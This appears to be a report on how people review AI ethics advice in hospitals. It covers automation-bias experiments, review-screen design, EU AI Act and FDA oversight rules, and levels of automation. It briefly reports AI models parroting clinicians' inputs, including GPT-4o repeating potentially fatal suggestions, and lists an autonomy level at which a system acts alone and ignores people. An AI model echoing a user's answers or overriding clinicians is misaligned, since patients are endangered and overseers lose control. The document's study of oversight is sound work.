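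In the third case, 66% of the people who had not yet seen the AI's wrong assessment judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. The people who judged first then saw the assessment and had to confirm or change their judgment. At that point, only 43% of them were right, compared with 34% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. After seeing the AI's assessments, 31.3% of those who judged first and 29.5% of the others were right in all three cases that the AI got wrong.

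Few people adopted the wrong assessment outright. In the first experiment, of the 74 people who judged first, 10 adopted it, 32 gave the right answer and 32 chose the middle option, a "medium" probability of guilt. The bad advice mostly made people less sure of a judgement that the evidence supported. An ethics reviewer might likewise drop an objection without being convinced it was wrong.

Recording a verdict first is still worthwhile because it preserves a judgement that the advice has not influenced. If a reviewer then changes her mind, the form can include a field for the fact or argument that changed it, and a colleague can compare the two verdicts. Agudo and colleagues recommend a similar process in which the person judges first, the AI gives a second opinion, and an independent person or committee examines any discrepancy.

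Physicians seem to do only slightly worse when they write their own answers before seeing the AI's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American physicians work through difficult diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI scored 87% on its own, so seeing its advice first would usually help. A reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes has more reason to answer before seeing its advice.

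The adviser should not see what the reviewer wrote, because it may repeat the reviewer's answers, and the reviewer could easily mistake that for independent support. Everett's team told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. Yet in a sample of cases where it had those answers, its own list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it worked without them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in 21 versions of eight models. Misleading notes from a clinician cut GPT-4o's rate of listing the right diagnosis by 30 percentage points but made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's suggestions that expert raters had judged potentially fatal.

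Bad advice can start with the case description. One that begins "the team wants to transfuse, but the patient is refusing irrationally" reveals which answer the user wants. The person entering the case should therefore leave out the team's preferred option, at least until the adviser has given its first recommendation.

### Steps that force people to think

Judging first is one of several "cognitive forcing" steps, which interrupt people before they can accept advice automatically. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) provided the early evidence for these steps in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a healthier one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation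 immediately. Others saw them only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing step. The forcing steps raised the share of correct choices from 8% to 27%, which closed a little under half of the gap with people who worked without any AI and got 49% right on the same meals.

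The forcing steps also had a drawback. Across all the meals, participants picked the right ingredient about equally often with forcing steps (57%) and without them (56%). Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of the meals, participants with forcing steps must have done slightly worse when it was right, at roughly 67% against 72%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that these steps reduce reliance on correct advice. Participants who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, did worse when it was wrong, which is a good reason not to choose a review process based on staff preference.

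Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. A forcing step may also lose its effect if the AI then argues with the person's answer. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people made an initial choice and then read why the AI's choice was better. They relied on wrong suggestions about as often as people who read an ordinary explanation. An AI ethics adviser that can read and rebut the reviewer's verdict might therefore cancel the benefit of recording it first.

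Any extra step should apply equally to accepting and rejecting the advice. In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulation of psychologists working with AI, an extra confirmation click before an override sharply increased acceptance. A simulation is weak evidence about real clinicians, but a form that requires a reason only for disagreement creates the same imbalance, so it should require a reason for either decision.

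### Warnings and traffic lights

A general warning is easy to give but may not help much at the moment of decision. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified samples of dark and light cells with the help of an AI that was wrong about one type of sample. On those samples, people made mistakes 32% of the time if they had been warned about AI errors and 35% if they had not, compared with 4% for people who worked without the AI. In the second phase, the error rates were 15% with the warning and 24% without it. The warning seems to have done more to stop people learning the AI's mistakes than to stop them following its advice at the time.

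A warning about the particular case should be more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one with 72 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. Each physician could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six written cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw a "nudge" that gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

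The physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all the gain came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 15 points per case. If the errors lowered scores as much as in the same team's earlier trial, about 14 points on average, the nudge offset roughly half of the loss.

The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so it can't show which part worked. The traffic light is also a second piece of automated advice, and some physicians may have deferred to it instead of thinking harder. That would help as long as the light was correct. To find out whether they had deferred to it, researchers would have to show some physicians a green light beside a wrong recommendation.

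Other models can often spot a wrong diagnosis that someone has planted, but on ethical questions they may share the adviser's bias against patient autonomy and approve a bad recommendation. An accuracy rating also has no clear meaning when both options are defensible. A traffic-light rating would be safer for points that can be checked, such as whether the adviser's summary matches the patient's record.

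The adviser could instead stay silent when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding uncertain AI output from clinicians reduced the harm from automation bias but led them to miss more cases of disease. Clinicians might take silence to mean that nothing is wrong. An ethics adviser that declines to answer should therefore say so and explain why.

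### Which explanations help?

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for advice from GPT-4 in an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan, for a total of 2,020 assessments. One group worked without AI, and the others received advice in one of the formats below.

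| Format | Gain in accuracy over no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | GPT-4's own accuracy | How often radiologists followed it when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 (-1.8 to 11.8) | 75% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 2.5 (-4.0 to 9.0) | 65% for the first on the list | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% | 30.4% |

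Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures don't support this well. Radiologists followed wrong advice just as often with the reasoning as with hardly any explanation. Part of the gain came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. The format still had an advantage after the team adjusted for this, but not when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

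The 80% for the ranked list is alarming but comes from only a few cases. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases in that format, compared with five and four in the others, and the cases it got wrong were not all the same across formats. Still, the result suggests that a list of alternatives doesn't by itself make people look beyond the first one. Spitzer and colleagues think that a list of five can look complete and discourage people from considering anything else.

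An AI's reasons for an ethical recommendation should at least be quick to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A reviewer can quickly check a reason such as "The patient signed a refusal on 3 March, page 12 of the record", but not three fluent paragraphs on beneficence.

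### Advice without a verdict

Some designers would remove the recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that even cognitive forcing is built around explaining the machine's decision. Miller proposes "hypothesis-driven" support, in which the system helps people examine the options they are considering. An ethics adviser built this way would set out the considerations for and against a transfusion and leave the reviewer to weigh them.

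Giving reviewers evidence without a recommendation is attractive because it leaves them no verdict to defer to. However, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested a system that gave evidence for and against each option and found that it did not improve people's decisions. The paper also cites an experiment in which hiding the recommendation and presenting evidence for several hypotheses did increase accuracy, so it is still unclear whether this approach works.

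Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied how directive AI advice should be. They gave each of 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose how to combine fluids with drugs that raise blood pressure, and five experts had rated every possible choice in advance. The AI's advice on these cases was often wrong.

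| What the physicians saw | Optimal decisions | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | n/a |

Physicians did best with the most directive advice, even though following it blindly would have given poor results. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, and this usually worked better than choosing a very different one. A few wrote that the advice had made them think again about the patient. The options were sometimes distracting, and one physician found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

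Only the difference between recommending a treatment and listing options to avoid was statistically significant, and no format was clearly better than working without advice. The experiment undermines the assumption that less directive advice is safer, but it doesn't show that ethics advisers should give a firm verdict. Ethical dilemmas also differ in whether they allow a compromise. A team that disagrees about continuing intensive care can agree to try it for three more days and then reassess, but giving any amount of blood would violate a patient's refusal of transfusion.

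### A review screen for ethical advice

Take the earlier invented example in which a man with moderate capacity refuses a life-saving transfusion. The transfusion scored +0.9 on beneficence, +0.1 on non-maleficence and -0.7 on patient autonomy, and the adviser narrowly recommended giving it. After the reviewer has recorded her own verdict, she could see this:

| Part of the screen | What it would show in this case |
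|---|---|
| Hard constraint | The rule against treating a competent adult who refuses does not apply, because the capacity rating is "moderate". It would apply if the rating were "full". |
| Recommendation and weights | Give the transfusion. Beneficence 0.4, non-maleficence 0.2, patient autonomy 0.4. |
| Weight at which the verdict flips | The recommendation changes if the weight on patient autonomy rises above 0.46. |
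| Strongest case for the other option | He has refused blood consistently for 20 years, and he gave the same reasons before he became ill. |

The flip point takes one line of algebra. If non-maleficence keeps its weight of 0.2 and patient autonomy has a weight of *a*, beneficence gets the remaining 0.8 - *a*:

total = 0.9 × (0.8 - *a*) + 0.1 × 0.2 - 0.7 × *a* = 0.74 - 1.6*a*

The total reaches zero when *a* is about 0.46. The adviser used 0.40, and many ethicists would accept either figure, so the reviewer can see that the decision is close. She can also see that the capacity rating matters more than anything else on the screen.

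For a general language model, the screen could show the profile measured in earlier tests, labelled as an average. In place of the flip point, it could show what the model recommends when the case is rerun with one fact changed. If the model recommends transfusion whether the man has moderate or full capacity, the reviewer has found a serious fault.

This screen is a proposal. Researchers have tested having people record their own judgement first, with mixed results, but apparently nobody has tested whether displaying weights or flip points helps a reviewer catch bad ethical advice. The closest tests of showing an opposing case, the *Evaluative AI* and contrastive experiments, found no improvement in decisions and no reduction in over-reliance. An opposing argument could also lead a reviewer to abandon a sound verdict. A reviewer who sees no alert from the constraint check may stop looking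 for a refusal that the adviser has missed, so the screen should name the documents that the adviser searched.

Layout probably matters too. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 clinicians, who were also observed working through cases with AI. They tended to scan a chatbot's answer for one detail that confirmed their view and then move on. They examined the reasoning more critically when it was laid out visually, and they disliked probabilistic language and nested screens. Twelve people are too few to settle the question, but their reactions favour a single page in plain words over a chat window.

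### When the reviewer and the adviser disagree

Philosophers have proposed three general rules for disagreements between clinicians and AI. The clinician could defer to the system because it is more accurate, overrule it because a human should have the final say, or ask another clinician. Kempt and Nagel defend the third rule for diagnosis. They argue that two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility in a way that a doctor and a machine can't.

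Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, reject deferring to the AI, overruling it and asking a second doctor as general rules for resolving disagreements. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician, Dr Parker, prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. The system has compared the patient with many others, but Dr Parker knows that this patient is stable and afraid of bleeding. Either deferring to the system or overruling it would discard some of this information. Asking a second doctor might cause a dangerous delay or lead to yet another suggested treatment. Dr Parker could instead settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the system had first suggested.

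Pozzi and colleagues argue that the right response to a disagreement between clinician and AI depends on whether it concerns the evidence, the weight the evidence deserves or the values at stake, and they advise against a standard protocol for every disagreement. They also warn about "false confirmation", in which the clinician and the AI agree but are both wrong. Kempt and Nagel's rule would miss those cases because it calls for a second opinion only when the two disagree.

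A defender of Kempt and Nagel could reply that a tired reviewer needs to know what to do next, and that without a protocol the more senior or more stubborn person will tend to win. The objection about delay is also weaker in ethics, where many decisions can wait a day. A hospital can take something from both positions by standardising how reviewers sort disagreements without fixing who wins them:

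| Source of the disagreement | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|
| Facts, such as a signed refusal missing from the adviser's summary | Check the record, speak to the patient, correct the case and run it again |
| A hard constraint that the recommendation would break | Reject the recommendation and report the fault |
| The weight of a consideration, such as the risk of bleeding | Ask the patient how much it matters to them |
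| Values that the patient's wishes can't settle | Take the case to a colleague or the ethics committee |

This scheme is untested. If the adviser recommends respecting a patient's refusal and the reviewer wants to treat the patient anyway, a second person should have to agree unless the emergency leaves no time. The reviewer may have information that the adviser lacks, but forced treatment can't be undone. A colleague should also examine a random sample of the cases in which the reviewer and the adviser agreed, to catch false confirmation.

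### When review adds more errors than it removes

Reviewers can reject good advice as well as bad, so a review may do more harm than good. The table compares two hypothetical advisers that each handle 1,000 cases. One makes 100 bad recommendations and the other makes 20. Reviewers wrongly override 5% of the good recommendations from each, but they catch a smaller share of the second adviser's bad ones because people tend to become less vigilant when errors are rare.

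| | 100 bad recommendations | 20 bad recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations caught | 60 (60%) | 6 (30%) |
| Bad recommendations that get through | 40 | 14 |
| Good recommendations wrongly overridden | 45 (5% of 900) | 49 (5% of 980) |
| **Errors after review** | **85** | **63** |
| Errors without review | 100 | 20 |

The first review removes 15 errors. The second more than triples the number, although the reviewers are no quicker to override good advice than before. Review reduces the total only if this condition holds:

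bad recommendations × share caught > good recommendations × share wrongly overridden

If reviewers caught 30% of 20 bad recommendations, they would have to wrongly override fewer than six of the 980 good ones, or about 0.6%, to correct more errors than they introduced. That is a demanding standard. In the Spanish trial of a diagnostic assistant, physicians failed to match a correct suggestion in 18% of consultations.

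Having a colleague check overrides would help. In the second example, reviewers override 55 recommendations, six correctly and 49 wrongly. If the colleague upheld all six correct overrides and reversed four fifths of the wrong ones, errors would fall from 63 to about 24. But if colleagues check only overrides, disagreeing with the AI becomes more trouble than agreeing, which is another reason for them to check some approvals too.

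The example assumes that every recommendation is either good or bad, and that someone could tell which. That is reasonable if "bad" means breaking a hard constraint or relying on a false fact. But when two options are both defensible, a reviewer who chooses the other one hasn't made an error, so many of the 49 "wrong" overrides might be harmless. The example also assumes that a reviewer who catches a bad recommendation replaces it with a good decision.

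It also counts all errors equally. Suppose each of the 20 bad recommendations would force treatment on a competent patient, while a wrong override would only delay a decision by a day. The second review prevents six forced treatments and adds 49 delays, so it is worthwhile if a forced treatment is more than about eight times as bad as a delay. Most people would probably think it is. A hospital should therefore decide which errors matter most before it judges whether the review is working.

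### Measuring how many bad recommendations reviewers catch

A hospital can't do this arithmetic until it knows its own catch rate. It could estimate that rate by adding seeded cases, which contain deliberately faulty advice, to the review queue alongside real ones. Experiments like the nudge trial plant errors in much the same way, but no one has tested whether seeding helps in an ethics review.

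Seeded cases should involve invented patients, and the hospital needs a reliable way to withdraw each case before anyone acts on it. Reviewers should know that seeded cases exist but not which ones they are. The faults should vary, because a committee that spots every violation of a hard constraint may still miss an omitted consideration or a false statement about the record. Some seeded cases should contain sound advice, to measure how often reviewers wrongly override it. For disputed dilemmas, the hospital can instead measure how much reviewers' decisions change when they are shown opposite recommendations.

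If reviewers catch 40 of 50 faulty recommendations, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points would take about 250 faulty recommendations. A service that reviews 1,000 cases a year and plants a faulty recommendation in one of every 20 would collect 50. A committee that sees two cases a week would need about ten years to collect that many at the same rate, so small hospitals should pool their results or run separate practice sessions.

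The result could still be too optimistic. Planted faults may be more obvious than real ones. Reviewers who know about the seeding may also read more carefully, which is welcome but lasts only while the seeding continues.

Override rates are much easier to collect, but they are misleading on their own. The 55 overrides in the second example could also come from reviewers who caught all 20 bad recommendations and wrongly rejected 35 good ones. The override rate would still be 5.5%, but there would be 35 errors instead of 63.

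Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system that officials in Catalonia use to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. The officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. This suggests over-reliance but doesn't prove it, because the figures don't show how often the officials could have made a better prediction. Changing a rating also requires a second person's approval, so some officials may have had doubts and let the rating stand.

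### Time and the authority to refuse

Every safeguard takes time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who wrote their own answers first spent about 11 and a half minutes on each case. At that pace, 1,000 reviews would take about 190 hours, not counting conversations with patients or relatives. If a hospital can't provide that time, it should send fewer cases to the adviser instead of shortening the reviews.

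Time pressure may make reviewers' mistakes worse even if it doesn't make them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though there may have been too few instances to detect a change. It did seem to make the bias more severe, pulling their answers closer to the AI's wrong ones. The pathologists were also reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, even when the suggestions were right. If reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, the review should therefore also check for under-reliance.

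Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. A junior doctor may notice that the adviser has ignored a refusal and still be unable to stop a consultant who wants to operate. The hospital should give reviewers access to the patient and the full record, the authority to pause any treatment that can safely wait, and someone senior to call when treatment can't wait. Agudo and colleagues point out that when an automated system makes a mistake, people tend to blame the human overseeing it. A reviewer with no time to check the advice and no power to refuse it would take the blame for errors they had little chance of preventing.

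## What the law requires of the human reviewer

European Union law will require hospitals to give the people who oversee certain AI systems the authority to reject the systems' output. In the United States, a program may be exempt from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can check the basis of its advice for themselves. It is partly unsettled whether either set of rules covers AI that gives ethical advice.

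### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI, and most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system professionally. The deployer of an AI ethics adviser would normally be the hospital.

Article 14 is mainly about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the amended text, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. "As appropriate and proportionate", those people must be able to:

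- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A stop button matters little for an adviser that only produces text, but the power to disregard its advice is essential.

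Article 26 requires hospitals, as deployers, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them (activeMind.legal, *Article 26*). A junior doctor who can't stop a consultant from operating would lack the necessary authority. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and inform people who are subject to AI-assisted decisions.

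### No proof that the review works

Article 14 does not require anyone to show that reviewers catch errors. It sets no minimum detection rate or review time, and it does not mention testing reviewers with planted errors or having them record a verdict before seeing the advice. A provider could argue that a warning on the screen and a page in the manual make reviewers "aware" of automation bias, although awareness did not protect the AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial.

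A court might read the law more strictly, since the first paragraph requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and decide that this can only be known by measuring it. But the second paragraph says only that oversight must "aim" to prevent or minimise risks, and the detailed list sets out the abilities reviewers must have without requiring particular results. A hospital that wants evidence that its oversight works will probably have to collect it on its own initiative.

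Article 14 requires a stronger check for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article has no equivalent rule for a system's advice to treat a patient who refuses.

Training requirements have become weaker. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires them only to "take measures to support" that understanding, not to guarantee any individual's level of knowledge. Unlike Article 14, this duty already applies, and it covers every AI system a hospital uses, including ordinary chatbots.

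### When the duties begin

The same regulation, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices and other products covered by the laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

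Systems already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers every copy of a model, so a hospital could buy an AI adviser in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26 because the first copy went on sale in early 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and this deadline may apply to systems in some public hospitals.

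This exemption is hard to apply to language models. An update can change a model's weights while changing few of its recommendations, and the regulation doesn't specify whether that counts as a significant change in design.

The duties may also be reduced for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which requirements it will limit because device law already gives equal or better protection. It may limit Article 14 but not Article 26, and the limits must not reduce the overall level of protection.

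### Is an ethics adviser high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I or the uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how the Commission interprets both. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

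Under the product laws, a stand-alone adviser is high-risk if it is a medical device that an independent body must assess under device law. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. Under Rule 11 of that regulation, as adopted in 2017, software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions generally needs independent assessment. So most of the argument is about whether ethical advice has a medical purpose.

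METHAD shows why this is difficult. Its advice on whether to treat a patient depends partly on the expected medical benefit, which sounds like informing a treatment decision. Its developers could reply that it assesses only whether treatment would be right, not what is wrong with the patient or which drug would help. That reply would suit a tool that only lists considerations for a committee to discuss, but it seems weaker for a system that returns a score for or against treatment. The developer's description matters a great deal because the intended purpose depends on the instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

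An adviser built into a larger medical product could also be high-risk as a "safety component" if its failure would endanger health or safety. In its draft, the European Commission counts incorrect outputs as failures. This test is poorly suited to ethical advice, because a forced transfusion may save the patient's life while violating her rights. However, the draft includes psychological trauma as harm to health, so the test might still cover such a case.

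Annex III covers fewer clinical dilemmas. It includes systems for "emergency healthcare patient triage" and, in another entry, systems for deciding who is eligible for essential public services (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A system that ranked emergency patients for the last intensive care bed would probably count, and one that recommended whether a patient should receive a costly publicly funded therapy might too. A system that advised on a competent patient's refusal of treatment fits neither entry, so it would be high-risk only under the product laws, even though a mistake could mean treating someone by force.

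An AI system can still be high-risk when a human makes the final decision. In one of its draft examples, the European Commission describes a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about an application for care benefits. The chatbot is high-risk because its answers materially influence the decision, even though the case handler remains responsible for it. A tool that only summarises medical reports for the case handler would be exempt if the handler must also review the relevant information in the reports.

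### A clinician who asks a general chatbot

Under the European Commission's draft, a general chatbot is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The provider can avoid this classification by clearly excluding those uses in all its materials. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertising promotes those uses.

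A clinician who asks about a patient despite such an exclusion is using the chatbot outside its intended purpose. It is unclear whether one question could make the chatbot high-risk. But anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that turned the chatbot into a triage adviser, with its own instructions and a link on the staff website, would therefore have to meet Article 14's design requirements. The original company would have to help by disclosing known limitations and failures, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

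### The FDA's four criteria

In 2016, the United States Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets that exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued three weeks earlier. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript from the consultancy Innolitics, lists the four criteria that software must meet to qualify for the exclusion.

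| Criterion | How an ethics adviser would probably fare |
|---|---|
| It does not process medical images or signals, such as heart tracings | Passes if it works from a written case |
| It displays or analyses medical information | Probably passes, since one FDA example uses patient preferences as an input |
| It supports a health care professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement | Doubtful if it returns a single verdict |
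| It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on them | Depends on the design and the time available |

An adviser that fails one of these criteria is a device only if it also meets the general definition, which raises the same question as in Europe about whether ethical advice has a medical purpose.

The third criterion favours software that offers a list of options. The FDA will not enforce device rules against software that gives only one recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy might cover advice to respect a valid refusal, but it would be much harder to apply when both options are medically reasonable. Software that gives a firm yes or no in those cases is therefore more likely to be regulated than software that sets out both sides.

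The exclusion is also limited to software for health care professionals, so software that makes recommendations to patients or their caregivers does not qualify. Ethics committees often include members who are not clinicians, such as philosophers or chaplains, and the guidance doesn't make clear how the exclusion would apply to software meant to advise the whole committee.

The fourth criterion rules out software for urgent decisions, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. Software designed to advise on a patient who is bleeding heavily and refuses blood would probably fail, while software designed for next week's committee meeting could pass. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not defined when a decision is "time critical". In the FDA's examples, software that predicts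 a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours remains a device, but software that estimates longer-term risk may not.

The FDA gives automation bias as its reason, since people have less time to consider other information when a decision is urgent, though having enough time doesn't ensure a good review.

### Could opaque weights pass?

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in testing. The software should also display relevant facts and any missing information for each patient. These recommendations apply no matter how complex or secret the software is, though developers may use other methods that achieve the same result.

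MedEthEx would do well because clinicians can read its rule. METHAD's developers could publish its connection strengths, the sources of its training cases and its test results. The connection strengths alone would not be enough, since few clinicians could use them to work out why a particular patient scored 0.2.

A general language model is the hardest case. Its developer could describe the training method and test results, and the model could list the facts and principles it used. On a lenient reading, that is enough, because clinicians can check the facts and weigh the principles for themselves. The FDA accepts machine learning as a method and asks only for a summary suited to the user.

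On a strict reading, the clinician must be able to review the actual basis of the recommendation, which a language model's written reasons may not be. This reading fits the statute's wording better, since checking a plausible justification is not the same as checking the basis. But the FDA's recommendations are mostly about documentation, so a developer might satisfy them without giving clinicians the actual basis. A cautious developer would also give clinicians the model's measured weights.

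The FDA adds that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. Such a test could show that clinicians understand the explanation without measuring how often they reject bad advice. If the software meets all four criteria, the FDA doesn't review it as a device, and the clinician may be the only person who checks its weighting.

### Who is liable?

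National and state laws on negligence and product liability largely determine who must compensate a patient after bad advice, which neither Article 14 nor the FDA guidance settles. Apparently no court has yet ruled on a case involving an AI ethics adviser.

A clinician who follows advice to treat a competent patient by force has still treated that patient without consent. The doctors in the Pindo Mulla case had a judge's order, and the European Court still found a violation. The judgment concerned Spain's responsibility, not the doctors' personal liability, but it suggests that a software recommendation would be a poor defence. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* adds that if a system causes harm, how far the overseer followed the provider's instructions will matter. A reviewer who skipped a check they required would find it hard to defend that decision.

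A reviewer who overrides the adviser can also face liability, because Article 14 protects the ability to reject advice but gives no immunity for what the reviewer does next. In a negligence claim, a court would generally ask whether the clinician's decision was reasonable, and either side could use the adviser's recommendation as evidence. A note written at the time, explaining why the clinician followed or rejected the advice, would help the clinician defend the decision.

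Others may share the liability. A hospital that gave its reviewers no training or authority would find it hard to blame them alone, especially once Article 26 applies. The developer may be liable for a defective product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

### What professional bodies require

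No professional body appears to have issued a rule on using AI in ethics consultation. Professional bodies' general statements on AI agree that people should make the decisions. The American College of Physicians published a position paper in August 2026, announced in *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026). According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), the paper calls for independent clinical judgement and respect for patient autonomy, and presents AI as an aid to physicians, not a substitute for them. The American College of Healthcare Executives' *Healthcare Leaders and the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that AI use "must always be subject to human judgment".

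According to DeCamp (2025) in *Ethics and AI in Healthcare*, the American Medical Association suggested that clinicians disclose their use of AI in clinical decisions and document it in the patient's electronic record. For an ethics consultation, a useful entry would name the AI adviser and its version, and record its recommendation and the reviewer's reasons. The patient or a later reviewer could then see whether a person had weighed the case or only approved the recommendation.

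## Deciding how much the system may do on its own

The law and professional bodies expect a person to make the final decision, but a hospital still has to choose how much of the preparatory work to give an AI ethics adviser. It could also let the system act on some decisions itself.

### Six roles, from searching the record to acting alone

The table lists six roles the system could play when a patient has refused a blood transfusion, from least to most autonomous. The last column gives the nearest level on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation, which they devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026).

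| Role | What the system does | Nearest level out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Supply facts and questions | Finds the signed refusal and asks whether anyone has assessed the patient's capacity | 1: no help with the choice itself |
| Lay out both sides | Lists the reasons for and against giving blood | 2: offers a full set of options |
| Propose weights | Suggests how much patient autonomy should count against the medical benefit | No exact match |
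| Recommend an option | Advises against the transfusion | 4: suggests one option |
| Act unless stopped | Blocks the order for blood in ten minutes unless a clinician objects | 6: gives people limited time for a veto |
| Act alone | Blocks the order and perhaps tells staff afterwards | 7 to 10: from informing people to ignoring them |

A hospital should treat a system that proposes weights almost like one that recommends an option, because once the scores and weights are on the screen, anyone can work out which option ranks highest. At level 5, the system carries out its suggestion as soon as a person approves it. An adviser connected to the hospital's ordering software would work this way, so a careless click could start treatment before a colleague noticed the mistake.

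Giving a system a single level of automation can also be misleading. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An advisory system could search the whole record unaided and still leave the choice entirely to people.

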